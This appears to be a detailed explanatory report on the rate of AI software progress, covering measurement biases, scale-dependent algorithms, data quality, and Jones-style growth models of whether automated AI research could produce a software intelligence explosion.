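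If the developers with the best software also train on the most data, their models do well for both reasons, but the statistical model can account only for the data. It therefore overestimates the effect of more data and underestimates software progress. If those developers instead use less data, because they can win without more, the model overestimates software progress. In Whitfill's simulations, a true growth rate of 45% a year could appear as 16.5% in the first case or 93% in the second, though he warns against taking the exact sizes of these errors seriously.

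He also gives a reason to suspect that the 2024 estimate is too high. The 2024 fit put the exponent β, which describes how loss falls with more data, at about 0.04, but experiments that hold the software fixed find about 0.37. The formula for the rate of progress divides by β, so a value nine times too small would make the rate nine times too high.

The factor of nine applies to the continuous growth rate, not the yearly multiple, so it would reduce 2.7× a year to about 1.1×. That would mean software had barely been improving. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. The 2024 paper attributes the gap to the scale of the models in its data.

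A rate as low as 1.1× a year is hard to reconcile with direct comparisons between models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 and scores much higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Anson Ho of Epoch AI calculates from this pair that software improved 2–5× a year. At 1.1× a year, five years of progress would have cut the compute needed to match GPT-3 by less than half.

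Whitfill's criticism applies less to the two 2025 statistical estimates. They are based on measuring the effect of compute across models that share a training recipe, so differences between companies don't distort that step. However, they rely on only two or three families of models.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, dropped the assumption of equal software and gave each major developer its own level of efficiency. Their statistical model covers 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Progress shared by the whole field raised efficiency 7.5× between the first part of that period and the last. The midpoints of those two parts are about 20 months apart, so the rate is very roughly 3.5× a year.

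That figure suggests that software has improved several-fold a year, and that the trend isn't just an artefact of ignoring differences between companies. Still, some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others. Even within one company, a model near the top of the range was about 41 times as efficient as one near the bottom. Companies could still choose how much compute to use based on how efficient they expect a particular model to be, so some of the bias that Whitfill describes may remain.

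Mertens and colleagues also show how much the least-compute method depends on whose models are in the data. The compute needed for a fixed score on their benchmark fell 50-fold over the period among major developers, but nearly 8,000-fold with small developers included.

### The gap in post-training

Post-training covers everything developers do to a model after it has learned to predict text, including the reinforcement learning behind today's reasoning models. The 2024 estimate excludes it, while the later ones include some of its benefits because they are based on tests of finished models. However, there are few public figures for how much compute post-training uses. If a developer uses more compute for post-training and the data include only pre-training compute, the gain looks like better software even though part of it came from more compute.

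This mattered little while post-training used little compute. Scher believes it used less than a tenth as much as pre-training for the vast majority of models in the 2023–2025 data. Grok 4 was an exception, and the error grows as more developers devote a similar share of their compute to post-training.

Longer reasoning causes a similar problem. Benchmarks usually record a reasoning model's best score, however many tokens it used, so a gain from using more compute to answer can look like a reduction in the compute needed for training. In Scher's Qwen example, the newer model took far less compute to train but more to run, because it used many more tokens per answer.

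The few attempts to measure post-training separately are rough. Ho lists one estimate that individual post-training techniques usually improved models as much as a 5–30× increase in training compute would, and another that early reasoning models gained about 10× on some science and maths tests. Both estimates are for particular improvements, not a yearly rate. The only yearly figure he found for post-training is 3×, from Anthropic's safety policy, which presents it as an informal estimate without explaining it. If pre-training and post-training each improved 3× a year and the gains multiplied, the total would be 9× a year.

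The Epoch Capabilities Index offers a rough check on the estimate of 3× a year. The best score has been rising 8 points a year faster than the scores of models without reasoning. Even if compute growth explained all the gains of models without reasoning, those 8 extra points would be equivalent to another 8× or 9× a year in compute. This assumes that extra compute raises reasoning models' scores no more than other models' scores, and it counts gains from longer answers as software progress. Still, it suggests that the estimate is too low for recent progress as a whole.

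### The best current guess

In February 2026 Ho reviewed this evidence for Epoch AI and estimated software progress at about 10× a year, counting all training compute, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. He acknowledged that the estimate is rough. His case for fast progress is that different methods, each with its own flaws, repeatedly give estimates of several times a year.

The evidence for "several times a year" is much stronger than the evidence for 10×. The studies that most directly try to separate software gains from compute gains give about 3.5× to 6× a year. The higher figures come mostly from catch-up progress or from less reliable methods. Ho's figure is above 6× partly because he tries to include post-training, which is reasonable, but nobody has measured the gains from post-training well.

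Newer estimates are scarce, and none of the work that Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page listed between March and late November 2026 appears to offer a new yearly rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) uses 3.22× a year (90% interval 1.54× to 6.75×), but this measures the cost of running a model rather than training it. The figure comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which found that the price of a given benchmark score fell 5–10× a year. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, that study looked only at models anyone can download, where competition should affect prices less, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware.

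The older 3× figure remains influential. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly 2–6× a year, based on a 2024 study. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) mentions the 6× estimate but uses 3× in its own calculation. It multiplies yearly gains of 1.5× from better hardware, 2.5× from higher spending and 3× from better software to get growth in effective compute of about 11× a year. Using Ho's 10× for software instead would give almost 38×.

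In Tadepalli's simulations, uncertainty about this rate accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether a software intelligence explosion happens, more than all the other inputs combined.

AI companies could narrow the uncertainty about how fast AI software is improving, because they know how much compute they used and can test old and new methods side by side. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) guesses that they already measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and asks them to publish the results. The companies would also need to report the size of their test runs, because some improvements save a much larger share of the compute in big training runs than in small ones.

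## Does the measured progress come from new algorithms, better data or larger scale?

If software had improved 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 would get about a million times as much out of each operation as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, whose best guess is 10× a year, finds this hard to reconcile with how similar the two models are. Both are Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, and DeepSeek's refinements don't look like a millionfold improvement. The two explanations he finds plausible are better training data and scale-dependent innovation, meaning improvements whose efficiency gain grows with the amount of training compute.

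### Putting the old parts back

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024. They began with ablation experiments on a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replacing one component at a time with an older one and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

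Most of the improvements were small. A newer activation function (the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input) gave a gain of 1.17×, a better way of encoding word positions gave 1.44×, and changes to the learning-rate schedule gave less than 1.05×. The two largest gains, both 1.87×, came from rearranging the steps that keep numbers inside the network in a stable range and from using a better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters.

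The gains also overlapped. If the separate gains from four of the changes had multiplied, together they would have given 3.43×, but undoing all four at once lost only 1.33×. A modern component may depend on other modern components, so that replacing it alone loses more than was gained by introducing it.

Replacing the Transformer with the older design it displaced brought the total to 6.3×. Gundlach and colleagues then multiplied this by published estimates for three improvements they hadn't tested: 2× for mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their parameters for each token), 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The result is about 60×, which still leaves a gap of more than 350-fold.

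### One old idea, growing gains

Most of that gap disappears if some gains grow with scale. Before the Transformer, the leading language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process text one token at a time and carry forward a running summary. A Transformer can access all earlier tokens directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at eight sizes and found that the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at about 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. By contrast, a Transformer with the four older components improved with compute at almost the same rate as a modern one.

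When capability is plotted against the logarithm of compute, each method is roughly a straight line. An improvement that helps equally at every scale shifts the line to the left, and the horizontal distance between the old and new lines is the efficiency gain. A scale-dependent innovation also makes the line steeper, so the gain grows with the size of the training run.

Suppose researchers discover such a method in year 0 and nothing after that. Compute grows 4× a year, and the method's advantage grows with the square root of compute.

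| Year (invented figures) | Compute used | Compute the old method would need | Apparent software gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 10× |
| 2 | 16 | 640 | 40× |
| 4 | 256 | 40,960 | 160× |

Software seems to improve 2× a year when measured against the old method, but it doesn't improve at all when measured against the method everyone has used since year 0. Gundlach and colleagues get the same contradiction from their estimates, in which a modern mixture-of-experts Transformer, scaled up along the historical trend, gains 63% a year in efficiency relative to an LSTM and 0% relative to an ordinary Transformer.

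Earlier estimates mostly excluded this possibility by assumption. Ho and colleagues recognised in 2025 that an innovation might raise the value of extra compute (k in their formula), but they had too little data to test this and assumed that software gains were the same at every scale.

The other big scale-dependent change was the switch from Kaplan's way of dividing compute between parameters and training text to Chinchilla's. The two give similar results at around 10²⁰ FLOP and then diverge, so the gain from switching grows with the compute budget. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from the scaling formulas and combined it with their experimental results.

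| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP (2023) | Gain at 2 × 10²³ FLOP (2025) | Share of the 2025 gain (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 725× | 846× | 68% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla | 3.7× | nearly 10× | 23% |
| All scale-independent changes | 2.6× | 2.6× | 9% |
| Total | 6,930× | 21,400× | 100% |

The compute levels follow the trend among notable models, but the largest training runs of 2025 used far more compute. The 2023 total is within a factor of about three of the 22,000× that Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain. Data selection or many small innovations could account for the rest.

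### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest Transformer runs in these experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷. The 2025 estimate therefore extrapolates more than five orders of magnitude beyond the Transformer runs and more than six beyond the LSTM runs, so small errors in the slope matter a lot. Between the two measurements above, the Transformer's advantage grew roughly as compute to the power of 0.42. If the true power were 0.32, the advantage after six more orders of magnitude would be about a quarter of what 0.42 implies.

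Another weakness is that researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but almost nobody has done the same for LSTMs. Better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap or even change its slope. Earlier evidence on slopes is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study of speech models in which Transformers scaled better than LSTMs, and a study of translation that found little difference between Transformers and Transformer-LSTM hybrids.

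The 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer allows a rough check partway along the extrapolation. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, compared its translation results with those of the best earlier systems and estimated a gain of 20–50×. Gundlach and colleagues' line gives about 91× for that year's level of compute. The comparison supports the claim that the gain is much larger than 6× in bigger runs, but the line may already be too high by a factor of two to four. (Translation is a different task from predicting web text, so the two figures needn't match exactly.)

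Even if the extrapolation is right, these two changes can't explain much of the progress since 2023. By then nearly every leading language model was a Transformer, and developers had known about the Chinchilla correction since 2022. The newer estimates of software progress mostly compare Transformers with each other, so the switch from LSTMs doesn't inflate them.

Mixture-of-experts could be a more recent example of an algorithm whose gain depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain as a constant 2×, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found larger gains, which kept rising with compute. One found a 7× gain at 10²² FLOP, and the other found 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP.

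### Do the biggest ideas need the biggest computers?

Sanderson and colleagues sorted seven well-known improvements into two groups. They call an improvement compute-independent if it gives similar gains at small and large scale, and compute-dependent if it helps in large runs but does little good, or even does harm, in small ones. They estimated each gain from published results, then tested five of the seven in models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters.

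| Improvement | What it does | Class | Published gain | 50M model | 110M model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Keeps internal numbers stable | Independent | 1.67× | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary embeddings | Encode word positions | Independent | 1.7× | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | Uses chip memory better | Independent | 1× (but 2–4× faster) | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| Multi-query attention | Saves memory when the model runs | Dependent | 1× | 0.67× | 0.93× |
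| Sparse attention | Looks back at fewer tokens | Dependent | 4.8–7× | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Mixture-of-experts | Uses part of the network per token | Dependent | 7–11× | not tested | not tested |
| Transformer | Looks back at all earlier tokens | Dependent | 20–50× | not tested | not tested |

Josephson (2025), one of the researchers on the project, guesses in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain so far. If so, he argues, the speed of takeoff would depend on how easily AI systems can find the next few advances of this kind, which are rare and hard to verify.

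The experiments support this less strongly than the published gains do. Neither of the compute-dependent methods tested ever beat the baseline. They did little harm in the larger model, but the claim that they help at scale rests on other people's results. The compute-independent gains also varied between the two models. The first three methods together gave 3.5× in the smaller model and only 1.8× in one about twice the size. Two sizes so close together can't show what happens over many factors of ten.

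### The case for better data

The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks that what is called "algorithmic progress" comes mostly from better data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) compares Llama 2 with Qwen3, which has a practically identical architecture and training setup but performs far better. Millidge attributes the difference to the training data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on huge amounts of synthetic maths, code and exam-style questions. Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about obscure old forum posts, but benchmarks don't test for that.

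Millidge also points to how much companies spend on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion in 2025, and he believes most of it came from big AI developers. The developers were paying doctors and scientists to write questions and worked answers, and contractors to build copies of websites for models to practise in. He admits that he offers no detailed evidence and argues largely from experience in the field.

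Synthetic data and distillation could explain part of the gain. Researchers usually don't count the compute used to train the teacher model, so some of the gain that seems to come from better data actually comes from that compute. Ho doubts that this explains all of it, because studies that try to exclude distilled models still find fast progress.

Millidge proposed testing this directly by training old and new model designs on old and new datasets with the same compute. Patel and Han ran much the same experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They chose a public training recipe and a public dataset to represent each stage from 2019 to 2025, trained combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, contained about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to. The newest,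 UltraFineWeb, contained pages that a trained classifier had selected from the whole web as most likely to help a model.

Better data gave a 12× gain in efficiency and better recipes gave 3.7×, so data accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying the two gains would give 44×, but going by the study's yearly figure, the newest recipe on the newest data was only about 15 times as efficient as the oldest combination. In Gundlach and colleagues' ablations, too, the combined gain was smaller than the separate gains would suggest.

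The two experiments conflict less than their headline results appear to. Patel and Han's oldest recipe is GPT-2, already a Transformer, and they found the best split between parameters and text for every combination. Their design therefore leaves out the switch to the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, the two changes that dominate Gundlach and colleagues' total. Gundlach and colleagues measured loss, which can't fairly compare datasets because some text is easier to predict than other text. They took their 3× figure for better data from other people's work. Both groups could be right if the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction produced most of the gains up to 2022 and better data produced most of those since.

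Data quality may matter less in the largest models. Patel and Han suggest that a small model needs clean text because its capacity is limited, whereas a large one can still learn from messy text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer with a huge compute budget would have to train on the same text many times. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which claims that filtering helps less as compute grows and that with enough compute it is best not to filter. The 12× gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP might therefore be much smaller at 10²⁶. Patel and Han didn't test synthetic data or material from human experts, which may remain more useful at large scale.

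### What is left for new algorithms

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) tries to separate the sources of progress more finely. His example is nanochat, a small open model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, a reduction of about 600×. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might account for 6× of this, better learning algorithms for 5×, code that makes fuller use of the chips for 2.5×, and better data for 8×. He offers these figures only as a plausibility check and says he has no experience training language models.

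Code optimisation can't keep giving gains like that for long, because a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time. Its gains are also easy to count twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, the extra traffic between them cuts the share of time they spend computing from 60% to 40%, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. The company might record a 1.5× software gain. An outsider who counted all the new chips at 60% and then added that gain would be counting the same improvement twice.

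Byrnes guesses that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, better learning algorithms have given less than a 10× gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. Patel and Han's recipes improved 24% a year. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss on fixed data, progress is consistent with about 60% a year since 2019. These rates are far below the several-fold yearly gains found in studies of released models. But they come from small models, so they would miss any innovation that helps only at scale. They also leave out reinforcement learning, and Byrnes doesn't estimate the gain from methods that let models handle much longer texts, though he considers them very important.

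### What would remain on fixed hardware

If software gains depend on growing compute, past trends overstate what researchers could achieve on fixed hardware. Using results from Gundlach and colleagues, Forethought estimates that efficiency rose 21,400× between 2017 and 2025 while compute grew, but would have risen only 155× for training runs held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency would then have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, with almost all of the gain coming from the switch to Transformers.

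Halving the pace of software progress would reduce it from 3× a year to about 1.7×. With no growth in compute, a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute would then take 12.6 years instead of 6.3. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) treats a halving as possible and says it could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion. The estimates behind such forecasts attribute all software progress to researchers, including any that came from running old ideas on more chips.

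Scale-dependent innovations would still be useful if compute were frozen. A developer with a large but fixed supply of chips would get the full benefit of a new one at that scale. By Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation, if nobody had thought of the Transformer until 2025, discovering it then would have raised compute efficiency about 846× on the chips already in place. The freeze would only prevent that gain from growing further. Forethought adds that large training runs may let researchers find ideas that nobody could have noticed in small ones, so progress on a large fixed supply of compute might even be faster than the historical record implies.

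That hope depends on there being more such ideas to find, and Gundlach and colleagues identified only two in more than a decade of research. Ho suspects that they are hard to find, since otherwise researchers would have found more already. He now considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than he did before looking into the question, but he doesn't rule it out.

Data may offer a way around the limit, because a model can learn more from a better RL environment without a larger training run. Ho observed in early 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than scale-dependence does. Patel and Han also pass on AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that many past improvements in datasets came from trying a change, training a model on the result and checking its score, and that automated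 researchers could do much of this work.

Most of the datasets Patel and Han tested are better selections from the same stock of web pages, and selecting from a fixed stock can only improve the data so much. Developers can keep building reinforcement learning (RL) environments, though RL may depend on scale too. A model has to succeed at a task some of the time before training has anything to reinforce, and several studies find that small models' performance levels off much lower than that of large models. Forethought considers it rather likely that RL works better at scale, but knows of no conclusive evidence.

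Millidge, who makes the strongest case that the progress comes from better data, became somewhat less optimistic about rapid progress as a result. He argues that if developers have to pay experts to cover one skill after another, their models still lack the core learning ability that a real AGI would need.

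## How is the growing difficulty of research put into an equation?

Forecasters need a rule that relates research effort to software progress. They can't simply extend past rates to a time when AI does the research, because both the amount of research and its difficulty would change. Most use a rule that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 as a theory of how whole economies grow. Forethought notes that his model can explain why growth stayed roughly constant over the 20th century while the number of researchers rose exponentially, which many rival theories struggle to do.

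### Jones's equation

Applied to AI software, the equation is

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is software efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it is rising. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ, which lies between 0 and 1, captures the loss from working in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many, because people duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating. The exponent β, which is above 0, is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the proportional growth rate:

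growth rate of A = δ · L^λ / A^β

With a fixed staff, this rate falls as the software improves. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate, so the next doubling takes twice as long. Steady growth therefore requires more and more researchers, and L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. Software efficiency then doubles λ/β times for every doubling of research labour. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, for example, a field that doubles its staff every year makes its software four times as efficient every year. (Economists call the model "semi-endogenous" because research inside the model produces the growth, but the long-run pace depends on a growing supply of researchers from outside it.)

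The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to software research. During steady growth, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. Analysts can therefore measure r before AI takes over the research by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of human research effort.

The choice of equation is an assumption. Forethought defends it with a theoretical argument that a field may contain many separate problems whose difficulty varies by many factors of ten, in which case each doubling of total effort solves roughly as many new problems as the last. Manufacturing followed a similar pattern, as the costs of transistors and solar panels fell by a steady proportion with each doubling of cumulative production over several decades. But making more panels isn't the same as doing more research, and Forethought lists this equation among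 the more likely sources of a mistake that would overturn its analysis.

### When AI supplies the labour

If AI does all the research, the labour supply depends on the software. Suppose a company devotes a fixed amount of compute C to running AI researchers. Doubling software efficiency lets it run twice as many, so

L = C · A

Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

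and dividing by A again gives

growth rate of A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

Everything except A is now constant. If r = λ/β is above 1, the growth rate rises as the software improves, and progress accelerates. If r equals 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, the software keeps improving but its growth rate falls.

More compute speeds up progress but doesn't change the threshold. A company with more chips would make faster progress at every level of software, but if r were below 1, its progress would still slow down.

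Readers may confuse Ord's r, which stands for the whole exponent 1+λ−β, with the ratio λ/β. Both equal 1 at the threshold, but elsewhere they usually differ.

### How long each doubling takes

Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of software efficiency takes 12 months. Each later doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, but twice as many AI researchers are available to do it, so it takes 2^(1/r−1) times as long.

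| | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Ord's exponent, 1+λ−β | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Work per doubling, compared with the last | 1.41× | 2× | 4× |
| Time per doubling, compared with the last | 0.71× | 1× | 2× |
| First four doublings, in months | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 12, 24, 48, 96 |
| Ten doublings (about 1,000×) | 40 months | 10 years | 1,023 years |

The dividing line is where each doubling of efficiency needs twice as much work as the last. In the invented example at the start, r would be about 1.7 where each doubling needed one and a half times as much work as the last, and about 0.63 where each needed three times as much.

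When r is 2, each doubling takes so much less time than the last that infinitely many fit into about 41 months, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects software efficiency to become infinite. He compares the curve to an exponential that fits the early part of an S-curve well and fails later. The model could still be useful if it described progress over many factors of ten before reaching some limit. Forethought likewise expects r to fall eventually, reaching zero at the physical limit of what fixed hardware can do. An acceleration would end once r dropped below 1.

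Progress can be fast at first even if r is below 1. Forethought gives an example in which full automation has already cut the doubling time to one month. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, and infinitely many doublings would fit into less than three months. The two cases look similar for the first few weeks, but the second doubling takes 41 days when r is 0.7 and 19 days when r is 3.

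The loss from working in parallel also affects the timing, even when r stays the same. Each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/r−1)) times as long as the last. If r is 2 but λ is only 0.5, each doubling takes 0.84 times as long as the one before, and the series that took 41 months takes about 75. Whether progress accelerates depends only on r, but how sharply it accelerates depends on λ as well.

Ord also shows that the singularity depends on the shape of the equation. In Jones's version, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a definite date. But suppose each AI researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers, perhaps because they learn a little from one another. If nothing else changes, then

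dA/dt = k · A · log(A)

A now grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date. Ord considers this a narrow special case, because even slightly harder ideas could eliminate it. He gives more weight to a separate argument that a singularity requires the time for each turn of the loop to shrink towards zero.

### Cheaper workers or smarter ones

In the step L = C·A, better software increases the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, without making them better at research. Ord therefore calls the result an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a labour explosion. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI developers could also choose to make the AI more intelligent at any point.

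Forethought deals with this by converting one kind of gain into the other. If making an AI more capable increases cognitive output as much as doubling the number of copies would, the improvement counts as one doubling of software. This conversion keeps the equation intact, but works only if some number of ordinary researchers could match a brilliant one. Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI finds this implausible, because the standard model then implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

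His alternative divides research into tasks, all of which contribute to the result. AI can do some of them, and humans have to do the rest. Better software increases the share that AI can do, which he calls capability. It also increases how much AI produces per chip on the tasks it can already do, which he calls efficiency.

Suppose research needs every task in a fixed proportion and AI can do 90% of the work. However many copies a company runs, research can go at most ten times as fast as it did with humans alone, because the same human staff still has to do the other 10%. If AI can do 99%, the ceiling rises to 100 times. (In Tadepalli's main case, plenty of work on one task partly compensates for too little on another, and the ceiling at 90% is about 370 times.)

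If AI learns to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, the company has to spread the same chips over more work, so raising the ceiling doesn't supply the labour needed to reach it. Because rapid progress on either efficiency or the ceiling can't make up for slow progress on the other, Tadepalli replaces the single condition with two. Each time cumulative research doubles, efficiency and the ceiling must both more than double.

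In Tadepalli's model, progress can therefore keep accelerating without full automation. The human share of the work never reaches zero, but it can shrink fast enough. The model doesn't fully solve the problem of quality, because within a single task Tadepalli still treats an outstanding answer as equivalent to an adequate one at lower cost.

### Separating the links in the loop

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph, rather than an exact formula, to describe how AI contributes to research. Arrows run from software to capability and from capability to further research progress. Each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage change in the output when the input rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities along a loop gives the loop's strength.

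Their basic condition for acceleration is

(software's direct effect on research) + (capability's effect on research × software's effect on capability) > 1

The first term, 1−β in Jones's equation, represents how past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder to find. The second represents the feedback loop through AI itself. If capability is just the number of AI researchers, the second term is λ, and the condition becomes 1−β+λ > 1, the same threshold as before.

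The loop could weaken if, for instance, AI improves only some parts of the training process. If two necessary parts each use half the compute, making only one of them vastly more efficient reduces the total compute needed by at most half. Progress could speed up for a while and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making models run faster, and less with designing new architectures.

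The loop could also accelerate without improving most of what people want from AI, because it depends only on the "narrow" capabilities that help with AI research. If these improved quickly while a lack of suitable training data held back abilities in messier areas, software efficiency could take off with much less effect on the economy.

Scale-dependent innovation creates a further problem. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case:

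capability = min(software, training compute) × training compute

Here "min" means the smaller of the two. If training compute is fixed at 100 units, improving software from 10 to 100 raises capability tenfold. Any improvement beyond 100 adds nothing until the developer gets more compute. Software could improve endlessly under Jones's equation, but most of those gains would be useless with a fixed stock of chips.

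Their rough calibration measures capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They assume that research effort and software efficiency have each grown about 3× a year, and that a year of software growth at this rate adds about 7 ECI points. Each point has therefore required about 15% more research effort than the last. For AI progress to sustain its own acceleration, each point gained would have to make research at least 15% more productive.

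Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents. They took the fourfold productivity gain from Claude that Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey and spread it over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true gain even further below the threshold. But they also think each new point helps research more than earlier ones did, so an average over more than a year could understate the latest gains.

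The threshold is uncertain too. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024. If better software had produced all of that rise, each point would have required about 8% more research effort, and a 9% gain per point would be just enough for the loop to sustain itself. That assumption is extreme because compute also grew. The calibration is therefore moderately good evidence that the loop wasn't sustaining itself over this period, but poor evidence about how close it is to doing so now.

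### Adding hardware and the wider economy

The analysis so far assumes a fixed amount of compute. But if more capable AI earns more money, companies can buy more chips and data, which make AI even more capable. This loop can operate within a single company long before AI has a visible effect on national output. Cunningham and colleagues add it to their condition by letting extra income pay for larger training runs and more data, or for the experiments and AI researchers that improve software. In principle, this loop could accelerate progress even if AI contributed nothing to software research.

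In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) derive a general condition for explosive growth in a network of this kind. Research in each sector can make research in the others more productive, and higher output can fund more research in all of them. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

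Two feedback loops can together keep progress accelerating even if neither could alone. Suppose AI does all the research on both software and chips, and, to use invented figures, each doubling of cumulative research doubles software efficiency 0.8 times and available compute 0.3 times. The supply of AI researchers is compute multiplied by efficiency, so it doubles 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 times, which is more than enough to keep progress accelerating.

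With more sectors, the calculation uses a matrix. Each entry is the percentage by which output of one thing, such as new software, rises when the stock of another, such as chips, is 1% larger. The condition is that the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, a number that measures how strongly the whole network feeds back on itself, exceeds 1. If software is the only sector, the matrix has one entry, 1+λ−β, and the condition is again that r is above 1.

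Davidson and colleagues run a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress, assuming full automation of software research and just 5% automation of research elsewhere, and it reaches a singularity within six years. They find that this result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough, a condition that resembles Tadepalli's capability condition.

Given these results, an r below 1 for software is weaker evidence against an eventual acceleration. They offer less support for a sudden one, because Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower. The eigenvalue condition alone doesn't determine the timing, just as r alone didn't in the software-only case.

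*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) applies a similar threshold to several developers, comparing the strength of the feedback loop with the growing difficulty of research. If developers share improvements, AI progress across the industry can become self-amplifying even when none of them could sustain it alone. An estimate of r based on one company's research could therefore miss an acceleration that depends on what its competitors publish.

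## What do measurements say about how fast AI research gets harder?

The best-known evidence that research gets harder comes from outside AI. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that research effort in several industries was rising substantially while output per researcher fell sharply. Chipmakers have kept doubling the density of their chips about every two years, but this now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. According to Van Reenen (2017), one of the economists on the project, research productivity has fallen about 5% a year for seed yields, and at a similar rate for the treatment of cancer and heart disease. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports the economists' finding that research effort has to double every 13 years to keep overall growth constant.

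These numbers alone don't imply that r, the number of times output doubles for each doubling of cumulative research, is below 1. Over roughly four decades, chip density doubled about twenty times while the number of researchers doubled about four times, so r was about 5. (When research grows exponentially, the number of researchers and their cumulative work grow at the same rate.) Forethought cites similar estimates of 5 to 7 for the price of computing power, though it thinks they may be somewhat high. For crops, r is only 0.4 if yields rise 2% a year while research effort rises 5%. For the productivity of the whole US economy, Bloom and colleagues' figures imply an r of about 0.32.

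Ideas got harder to find in all these fields, but r ranges from about 0.3 to 5. With automated research, progress in AI software would speed up dramatically if its r is close to the value for chips, but would soon slow down if it is close to the value for crops.

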